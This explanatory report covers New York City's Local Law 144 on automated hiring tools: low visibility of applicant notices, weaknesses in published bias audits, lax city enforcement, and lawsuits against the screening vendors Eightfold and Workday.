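The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audit reports, and often found neither within the half hour. Employers that published these documents put them in a website's footer, in a careers FAQ, behind a drop-down menu or in a PDF. Most applicants who knew to look for them would presumably give up much sooner than the students did.

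The students also had trouble recognising the right documents. Large employers' websites contained privacy notices, financial audits, diversity reports and pay audits, which could all be mistaken for them. Of the records that students thought might be audit reports, 31% were audit reports and 20% were notices under the law. Students were told to submit anything plausible, which explains some of the errors, but an ordinary applicant would not have had a researcher to correct them.

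Some documents were confusing. Students mistook several for notices when they actually assured applicants that the company did not use AEDTs, or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on an AEDT alone does not exempt an employer from the law, since the tool's score can still be the most heavily weighted of several criteria. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data that the tool used.

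The 387 emails to employers produced 26 completed surveys, a response rate of about 7%. Of the employers that responded, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. It is unclear from this answer how many used no screening software and how many used it in a way they considered exempt. The low response rate also makes it hard to generalize to the employers that did not reply.

### What the search could not see

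The students did not submit applications, because the researchers did not want to harm the students' job prospects. This meant they could not see any notices that employers emailed to applicants, which are more likely to reach an applicant than a notice in a website's footer. The study measured what an outsider could find, which may be less than what applicants received.

Emailed notices probably do not explain many of the gaps, though. An employer that emails its notices must still publish its audit results online, and only 14 of the 267 employers with city jobs visibly did so. If large numbers of applicants did receive notices by email, many employers must have sent the notices but ignored the requirement to publish their audits, or hidden the audits where the students could not find them.

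Employers that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs. Shops, warehouses and restaurants may use different software and publish either more or less about it. The data are also three years old and come from the first few months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black had found published results from only five companies that September, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

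No comparable count of notices appears to have followed. The closest later evidence is a statement by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, republished by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). After auditing the city's enforcement, he concluded that applicants were often unaware of the AI tools that screened them, but the statement gives no figure. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. It is unclear whether the study will count the notices that job applicants receive.

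### Seven explanations for a missing notice

The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing notice breaks the law or means that the law does not apply. Because of this uncertainty, they did not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Each employer either complies or does not, so the term describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done.

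The researchers listed seven possible causes, which can occur together. They have quite different legal consequences:

| Why nobody can find the documents | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still seeking an audit | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
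| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit results |
| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because website postings must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Students found notices from 12 of the 267 employers with city jobs, but the share of covered employers that posted one is unknown. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how it weighs scores in hiring, which cannot be determined by searching websites. The law could conceivably have applied to 15 of the 267, in which case 80% of covered employers had posted a notice, or to 60, in which case only 20% had.

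Null compliance also weakens complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks people filing complaints for the name and type of the automated employment decision tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants who received no notice are the least likely to know the tool's name, though they have the best reason to complain.

A regulator could learn more than the public can. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner has subpoena power, and it advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. An investigator with an employer's records could at least check which criteria the employer used and how it weighted them.

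The researchers would rather widen the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest requiring employers to send audits to a common repository. An outsider who knew that an employer ranked applicants with software would then know that the employer had to give notice. The law would probably also cover tools with little influence on decisions, which is what employers' lawyers disliked about the rules that Illinois drafted and withdrew in 2026.

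### Why an employer might publish nothing

Employers had some reason to be confused. When the city enacted the law, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, writing for the employment law firm Littler, predicted that it would make a broad range of tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. The department then proposed rules, revised them and postponed enforcement. It published answers to common questions two business days before enforcement began, according to Ray, Sislak and Freedberg in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*. A week after enforcement began, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* (2023) that many questions remained.

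Some of that uncertainty should have faded by now, but the central question, whether the law covers a particular tool, is no easier to answer. DLA Piper calls it "highly fact-specific", and an employer has to examine how its staff use each score. Two honest companies with the same software could correctly reach different answers.

Employers also take a legal risk by publishing an audit. The law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but an audit showing a large gap between groups could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. (The total could be higher if each applicant who gets no notice counts as a separate violation, which the researchers thought unclear.) A discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might advise that publishing a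 bad audit is riskier than withholding it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

An employer that gives notice under Local Law 144 effectively admits that it uses an automated employment decision tool and so must publish an audit. The notice itself costs little and reveals little that could hurt the employer in court, but the audit is expensive, so employers that want to avoid it have a reason not to send the notice. A separate duty to tell applicants about any screening software, like the one Illinois has had since January 2026, does not create that problem.

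### Whether informed applicants can discipline employers

An applicant who finds the notice and the audit still has to work out what the audit means for her. The researchers judged that none of the published reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. She would also need to compare the audit with the bias of human recruiters, which no law requires employers to publish. If she avoids a flawed screener, she may end up with a recruiter who is worse.

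Avoiding employers that publish a notice could easily backfire. In the example above, an applicant who dislikes the screener can see that Employer A uses it, but not that Employer B does too. If she skips A and applies to B, the same software will score her, without the notice and perhaps without an audit. Employer A loses an applicant because it was open, which discourages the disclosure the city wanted.

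It is also unclear whether employers would notice applicants withdrawing in protest. If 5% had withdrawn from the British company that received 10,000 applications for 100 places, it would still have had 95 applicants for each place. It would have seen slightly fewer applications without learning why. The audit would not necessarily show the loss either, because it compares groups' success rates among those who applied. If half of the Black applicants stayed away and the rest succeeded at the same rate as before, the audit result for that group would not change.

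*Null Compliance* cites research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. A notice about bias could similarly discourage the people it is meant to protect, though nobody appears to have tested this for Local Law 144.

The best sign that the law changed anything is that one company told the researchers it had stopped using AEDTs for jobs in New York City to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law's most promising effect is that employers have to find out what their tools do, measure the results and ask whether they need them. That effect does not depend on applicants reading a notice. But the example is one company's account, and the researchers add that less use of hiring algorithms could mean either more or less discrimination overall, depending on how people make the decisions instead.

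## New York City's published bias audits and the enforcement of the law

An applicant who finds a bias audit sees a table of rates and ratios for groups of people, usually with little explanation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring software.

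### How the ratios work

When software decides which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, which is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for each racial or ethnic category and for combinations such as Asian women, so one audit can contain 20 or more ratios.

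Other software only gives scores. The auditor then uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scored above the sample's median. This can be misleading, because few employers reject exactly the bottom half. Imagine that 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 30, and 20 of those are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5, but the audit would still show 0.92.

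American employers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact means that a hiring practice disadvantages the group with the lower rate. The ratio for women in the first example is exactly 0.8, and would be lower if one fewer woman had advanced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

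Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An employer whose software gives one group a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's results. The four-fifths rule may lose its federal backing. Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines that contain it, with a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

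A good ratio also does not mean that the software picks good employees, because choosing people at random would give every large group a ratio close to 1.

### What the 116 audits contained

The search took hundreds of hours and produced 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while over 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it.

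Some audits disappeared during the study because employers or auditors posted a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report for 2024. An employer needs a new audit each year if it keeps using the tool, but some of the employers with the other 12 reports may have stopped using theirs.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, but not when they compared men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no clear pattern in the rest.

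A low ratio for a small group may mean little. If half of the most successful group advances and another group has only ten applicants, one more or one fewer of them advancing changes that group's ratio by 0.2. The law lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They often left out Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so people in these groups often learn nothing about how the software treats them. The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it also doesn't show applicants how the software treats disabled or older people.

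Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating impact ratios. The divisor is the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because of this disagreement.

Basic facts were often missing from the audits. In 62% of them, the researchers could not tell which job the software had screened for, and in 86% they could not tell when the employer had first used it, although the law requires that date. Some audits presented results more confidently than the data justified. One used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

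### Whose applicants the auditor counted

An audit on an employer's website may contain little or no data about that employer's own applicants, because the law lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools with many identical figures, and researchers thought the figures probably came from the same underlying analyses.

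Pooling employers' data is a sensible way to get a large enough sample, but it can hide one employer's bad results. Suppose nine employers together advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a tenth sets a higher threshold and advances 30 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women. The tenth employer's ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4. The pooled rates are 48% for men and 46.2% for women, so the audit the tenth employer posts can show a ratio of 0.96.

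When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make the source clear. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

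### How missing data can hide a failure

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. The auditor has to report how many people are missing but leaves them out of the ratios. An invented example shows how this can turn an apparent pass into a failure under the four-fifths rule:

| Applicants | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
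|---|---|---|---|
| Those who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Those who did not | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 | Unknown to the auditor |
| Everyone | 68 of 130 | 54 of 130 | 0.79 |

The auditor would publish a figure of 0.90, but the true figure is below 0.8 because the women who did not state their sex fared worse than those who did. This kind of error could equally make fair software look biased.

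Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move each published ratio. They assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, then calculated the group's selection rate twice, first as if none of these people had advanced and then as if all of them had. If *a* members of a group applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* other applicants have missing data, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). For the women in the table, these limits are 45/160 and 105/160, or 28% and 66%. Dividing by the men's known rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.56 and 1.31.

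By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this overstates the problem, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people were distributed among groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more useful, but it still measures how many ratios could be below 0.8 rather than how many were.

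Auditors could narrow the range fairly easily. The employer knows which people with missing data advanced, so the auditor could publish that group's selection rate. The researchers recommend this, but the law does not require it.

### Why published results look good

The earlier study of 391 employers, *Null Compliance*, found that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues give the figure as 96% of 386 ratios, from 13 audit reports. This is compatible with their own finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because a single audit can contain many ratios. For example, if an audit has 20 ratios, and each has an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. Real ratios are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

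Employers with bad results may keep them private, so the finding that 96% of published comparisons meet the four-fifths rule may not hold across the city's employers. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits, and 80 get good results. If half of those 80 publish, but only two of the 20 with bad results do, the public sees 42 audits, of which 95% look good, compared with 80% of all the audits. According to JD Supra, an amendment to New York State's human rights law highlights the risk of using a tool with bad results.

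There are more innocent explanations. *Null Compliance* notes that vendors and employers have a strong incentive to aim for a ratio of 0.8. Some may have improved their software to reach it, and others may have stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (September 2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid these tools altogether, even without enforcement. The published ratios cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

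An audit can still be useful to an applicant. If it uses the employer's own recent data for the job she wants, has few gaps and shows a ratio of 0.5 for a large group she belongs to, she has good reason to ask for another process or look elsewhere. Few of the published audits include enough information for her to tell whether they meet these conditions. A high ratio should reassure her much less, because many things can raise it.

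### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and concluded in a December 2025 report (2024-N-6) that enforcement was ineffective. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

Some complaints may have gone astray. State auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that staff sent many callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department's online instructions did not explain how to file this kind of complaint.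 (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firms' accounts agree with theirs on the main findings.)

But bad call handling can't be the main reason for so few complaints. If real callers succeeded as often as the auditors did, two complaints would represent about eight attempts. For comparison, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, received 368,536 applications in one fiscal year, according to its comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page for *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

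The larger problem is that people can complain only about violations they know about. A driver notices immediately when a ride-hailing app locks him out, but a rejected job applicant gets the same email whether a recruiter or a program rejected her. If the employer also withholds the notice, she has no reason to suspect that it owed her one. An employer that ignores the law completely may therefore attract fewer complaints than one that posts a flawed notice, so the department cannot treat a low number of complaints as a sign that employers comply.

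The department carried out one review without waiting for complaints. It checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Some of these may not be actual violations, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain.

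The department had an enforcement workbook and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether companies might have broken the law.

Another weakness was how the department chose the 32 companies. It took their names from Cornell University and ACLU publications that listed companies with published audits, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply and not those that had published nothing. *Null Compliance* had described the department as having no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. He suggested looking for leads in EEOC discrimination cases and Federal Trade Commission complaints, which may already name a vendor or employer.

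### What the city agreed to change

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, and a record of each complaint from receipt to outcome. It also agreed to consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software.

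The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that state auditors had found, though it might review some. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are an understandable reason for an agency that also regulates tow trucks, debt collectors and funeral prices. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because the department had declined to do the work that would produce such evidence. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints would miss.

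Soon afterwards, around the start of 2026, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner. WilmerHale reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy Levine set out in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws against technology companies.

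There is less sign of change in the rules for hiring software. The department's page still gives the version of the rules that took effect on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year from July 2026, includes nothing on automated employment decision tools, and neither did the previous year's agenda. These agendas are not complete, since the latest one omits a proposed rule on AI chatbots that WilmerHale mentions.

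A bill in the City Council would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. According to Hoodline, the office would run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement action. The portal would let people complain without calling 311, but it would not help applicants who do not know that software screened them. It would help them more if the department looked for violations itself. Levine could start doing that before the bill passes, if the Comptroller is right that the law already allows it.

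## Lawsuits that use older laws to question a screener

New York's enforcement relied on complaints from people who seldom knew that software had scored them. A few rejected applicants have instead sued under laws that Congress passed between 1964 and 1990, none of which mention AI. Depending on the law, an applicant might obtain a copy of a report about herself, hold a vendor liable for biased results, or get a different test. So far judges have mostly decided which claims may continue, and no court has decided whether the screeners in these cases broke the law.

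### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers, commonly including background checks on job applicants. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026), from a suit against the vendor Eightfold AI, recounts the worries that led to the act. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, told the Senate about a company whose files on 45 million people recorded their drinking, marital quarrels and reputation, largely from conversations with neighbours. A Senate report warned that people who do not know they were denied a job because of a report cannot tell their side of the story.

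The act sets out an order of events for when an employer uses such a report. The table compares that order with what Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, the two plaintiffs in the Eightfold case, say happened to them. No court has tested the allegations in the right-hand column.

| Stage | What the FCRA requires | What the two applicants allege |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report | Neither received one |
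| Authorisation | The applicant agrees in writing | Eightfold did not make employers certify that they had obtained this agreement |
| Before rejection | The employer sends a copy of the report and a description of the applicant's rights | PayPal and Microsoft sent neither |
| Final decision | After a reasonable wait, the employer may reject the applicant and must send an adverse action notice | Microsoft sent Bhaumik an automated rejection two days after one application |
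| Dispute | The reporting company shows the applicant her information on request, investigates errors and corrects them | Neither could review or correct anything |

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains to employers the two notices they send applicants. The employer sends the first, the pre-adverse action notice, while it can still change its decision, then waits to give the applicant time to respond.

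The authorisation is the weakest part of this procedure. Kistler and Bhaumik's lawyers argue that it implies a right to refuse, but the act does not require an employer to keep considering an applicant who refuses. Employers can make authorisation a condition of applying, and commonly do. An applicant who objects is then no better off than someone who refuses an AI-scored video interview in Illinois.

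The copy of the report helps an applicant much more than the conditional authorisation does. Suppose a background check lists a conviction that belongs to another man of the same name. The applicant receives the report before the employer rejects him and points out the mistake. The reporting company then has to investigate, and if it corrects the report in time, he may still get the job. The authorisation does not help him. Neither Illinois's video interview law nor New York City's Local Law 144 entitles applicants to a copy of their score.

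### What Eightfold's score contains

Kistler and Bhaumik sued in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case is now in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address that contained Eightfold's name. Bhaumik, a project manager with over ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft, where the jobs she did not get included one on its "Responsible AI" programme.

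Much of what the complaint says about the software comes from Eightfold's own publications. The product gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point, for a particular job. A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job description. The software then calculates a set of features:

- how far the applicant's skills overlap with those the job requires
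- how well past job titles, and the titles the applicant is predicted to hold next, fit the post
- how similar the hiring company is to the applicant's past employers
- how likely the applicant is to join a company of that kind
- how closely the applicant resembles the hiring manager and successful employees in the same job

A final model combines these features into a ranking. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings with known outcomes. The complaint alleges that employers typically read only the highly ranked applications and often discard the others.

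The claims about these two women are less certain. Their lawyers allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Lawyers use this phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. The complaint does not give either woman's score or identify a mistake in her file, which would be expected if nobody showed it to her. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes Kistler telling the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me".

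The two applicants claim that Eightfold and its customers skipped the procedure that the FCRA requires, so they do not need to prove that the scores were wrong or biased. This makes the FCRA attractive to people screened in secret. But the applicants must first show that the act applies to Eightfold.

### Whether a match score is a consumer report

The act covers a "consumer report" from a "consumer reporting agency". An agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A report is any communication from an agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding on employment, credit or insurance. These definitions don't require a report to be written by a person or to concern a debt.

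The plaintiffs argue that the law covers Eightfold because the company gathers information, evaluates it and sells the result to employers. They compare it to companies that compile personal information and sell reports for credit, housing or employment decisions, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026), and in April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems for internal use, and that the software analyses information applicants have provided, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

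The argument has some force. An employer that wrote its own program to rank CVs would not be supplying reports to anyone else, and it would be odd if renting out the same program made a vendor a credit bureau. A decision about LinkedIn also helps Eightfold somewhat. LinkedIn sold recruiters a search that listed people who had worked at the same companies as an applicant, without telling the applicant (Mintz, 2015). Applicants sued under the FCRA, and a federal court in California dismissed the claim, partly because users had given LinkedIn the information themselves to share it.

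Much may therefore depend on where the data came from. A vendor that compares an applicant's CV with a job advertisement, returns a number to the employer and deletes everything looks like a supplier of office software. If the vendor also adds the applicant's posts on a programming site, records from other employers and guesses about her personality, then keeps the profile for later use, that profile is much closer to the files Proxmire described. Sagafi and colleagues place Eightfold in the second category, citing a privacy policy under which it takes data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and draws inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. A motion to dismiss cannot settle what the software did with these two applications, because that is a question of fact.

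In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the FCRA, wrote that a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. That reading would cover nearly every vendor of machine-learning screeners, including those whose screeners read only the CV. But the bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs can cite its reasoning but cannot rely on the agency's support.

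No ruling on Eightfold's motion appears to have been reported. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) treats the claim that a match score is a consumer report as a new step in litigation over hiring software, so earlier cases give limited guidance on how the judge will rule.

### What winning would give applicants

According to the complaint, the FCRA provides statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, without proof of financial loss. If 10,000 people each proved one violation, the damages would total $1 million to $10 million. These damages are available only for wilful violations. Courts do not treat a violation as wilful if the company followed a reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Eightfold could lose on the definition and still owe little under the FCRA. A similar California law, which the plaintiffs also invoke, provides at least $10,000 when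 someone sues alone, but that minimum does not apply in class actions like the one Kistler and Bhaumik have proposed.

Future applicants would gain a copy of the report before a rejection, but the act's dispute procedure suits some parts of a match score better than others. An applicant could easily show that the software had recorded the wrong employer or missed a degree. She would find it much harder to prove that a prediction of 2.5 out of 5 was "inaccurate", or that she resembled the hiring manager more than the model had calculated. The act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the file that an agency must show people on request, which gives Eightfold an argument for disclosing the underlying facts but not the score. The employer's separate duty to send a copy of the report before rejection contains no such exception. (European data protection law starts from the decision instead,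 and gives people some access to the logic behind it.)

Employers would also have to change a lot. At the British company with 10,000 applications for 100 places, a comparable rule could mean sending thousands of reports and waiting for replies before closing the applications. Some employers would stop using outside scores, and others would presumably ask vendors for software that kept all the data in-house. Vendors would then compile fewer dossiers on applicants, but applicants might lose the right to see their scores.

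### Suing Workday without having seen a score

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley did not claim a right to see anything. Many large employers use Workday's software to receive and process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down.

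He accused Workday of disparate impact, or adverse impact on a protected group, which can be unlawful even if unintended. To win, a plaintiff must identify the practice, show that it affects the group significantly differently, and show that the practice caused the difference. An applicant who has never seen a score, a model or another applicant's result seems to have no way to start proving this.

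Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's original complaint against Workday in January 2024 but let him try again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the new complaint alleged that employers had rejected him at the screening stage for a wide range of jobs he was qualified for, sometimes outside business hours and within an hour of his application. In July 2024 Lin held that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his claim that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for reasons other than his qualifications. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency. But she let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of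 choosing whom to reject.

Plausibility is a low standard, and a pattern of rejections is weak evidence of bias. If a qualified applicant has an independent 10% chance of an interview each time, a run of 100 failures would happen by chance about once in 38,000 cases and would clearly need explaining. If the chance is 3%, the same run happens about once in 21 cases, so a great many of the millions of job seekers will have one without any bias. Long runs become more common still if many employers use one model, which may reject the same applicant everywhere for reasons unrelated to age or race.

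A rejection that arrives at night, within an hour of the application, is better evidence that software made the decision, because a recruiter probably did not write it. But it does not show why the program rejected the applicant. The employer may have told the software to reject everyone who lacks a certain licence. Lin has treated the source of the criteria as decisive for who belongs in the case. She wrote that if the software only applies criteria that the employer chose, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

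### The notice to people over 40

The age claim became a collective action, which people with similar claims must opt in to join, unlike an ordinary class action. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the plaintiffs to notify applicants aged 40 or over who had used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. By then, four other applicants over 40 had described similar experiences, each having submitted hundreds of applications.

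Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group because its software makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a person with a "low" result could belong to the group, though the parties still had to decide where to set the cutoff. She also held that members did not need to show that they would have got the job, because the injury in a request for an order to stop the practice is having to compete on unequal terms. Claims for money could require more individual proof.

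The company also argued that the group was too large. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired, and required the company to identify the customers that used them.

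The court finalized the notice plan on 2 December 2025. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to submit a form, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers that KCCR carried. For some of them, the notice was probably the first sign that AI might have been involved in an application they had made more than five years earlier. It came far too late for them to prepare or ask for another process, and they could not learn from it whether Workday's AI had scored them.

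More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit, about 0.015% of those Workday had said might qualify if that group numbered only 100 million. The comparison is rough because the final definition of who could join covers fewer people than Workday's estimate did, and because people may have missed the notice, doubted that it concerned them, or not wanted to sue a company whose software they still needed to apply for jobs.

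### Which claims survived in 2026

Workday tried again to narrow the case, and on 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through the ruling claim by claim in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs may use California's employment discrimination law even for applicants and jobs outside California, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the software from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, the vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. This is perhaps the most important point in the decision for vendors based in California, since a rejected applicant does not have to sue each employer separately.

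Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may argue that the software disadvantages disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, without deciding whether the bias exists. She also struck out a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff.

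Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the bias-testing data, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, partly because Workday's lawyers had curated them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding those results from the plaintiffs. New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers that use a covered tool to publish a summary of its bias audit, though these summaries are often poor.

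Workday also asked to appeal immediately a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Lin refused in July because an appeal at that point would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court may still disagree later.

### No evidence that the software scored them

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the broader classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Applicants could not tell at the start whether Workday's AI had evaluated them, and Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all.

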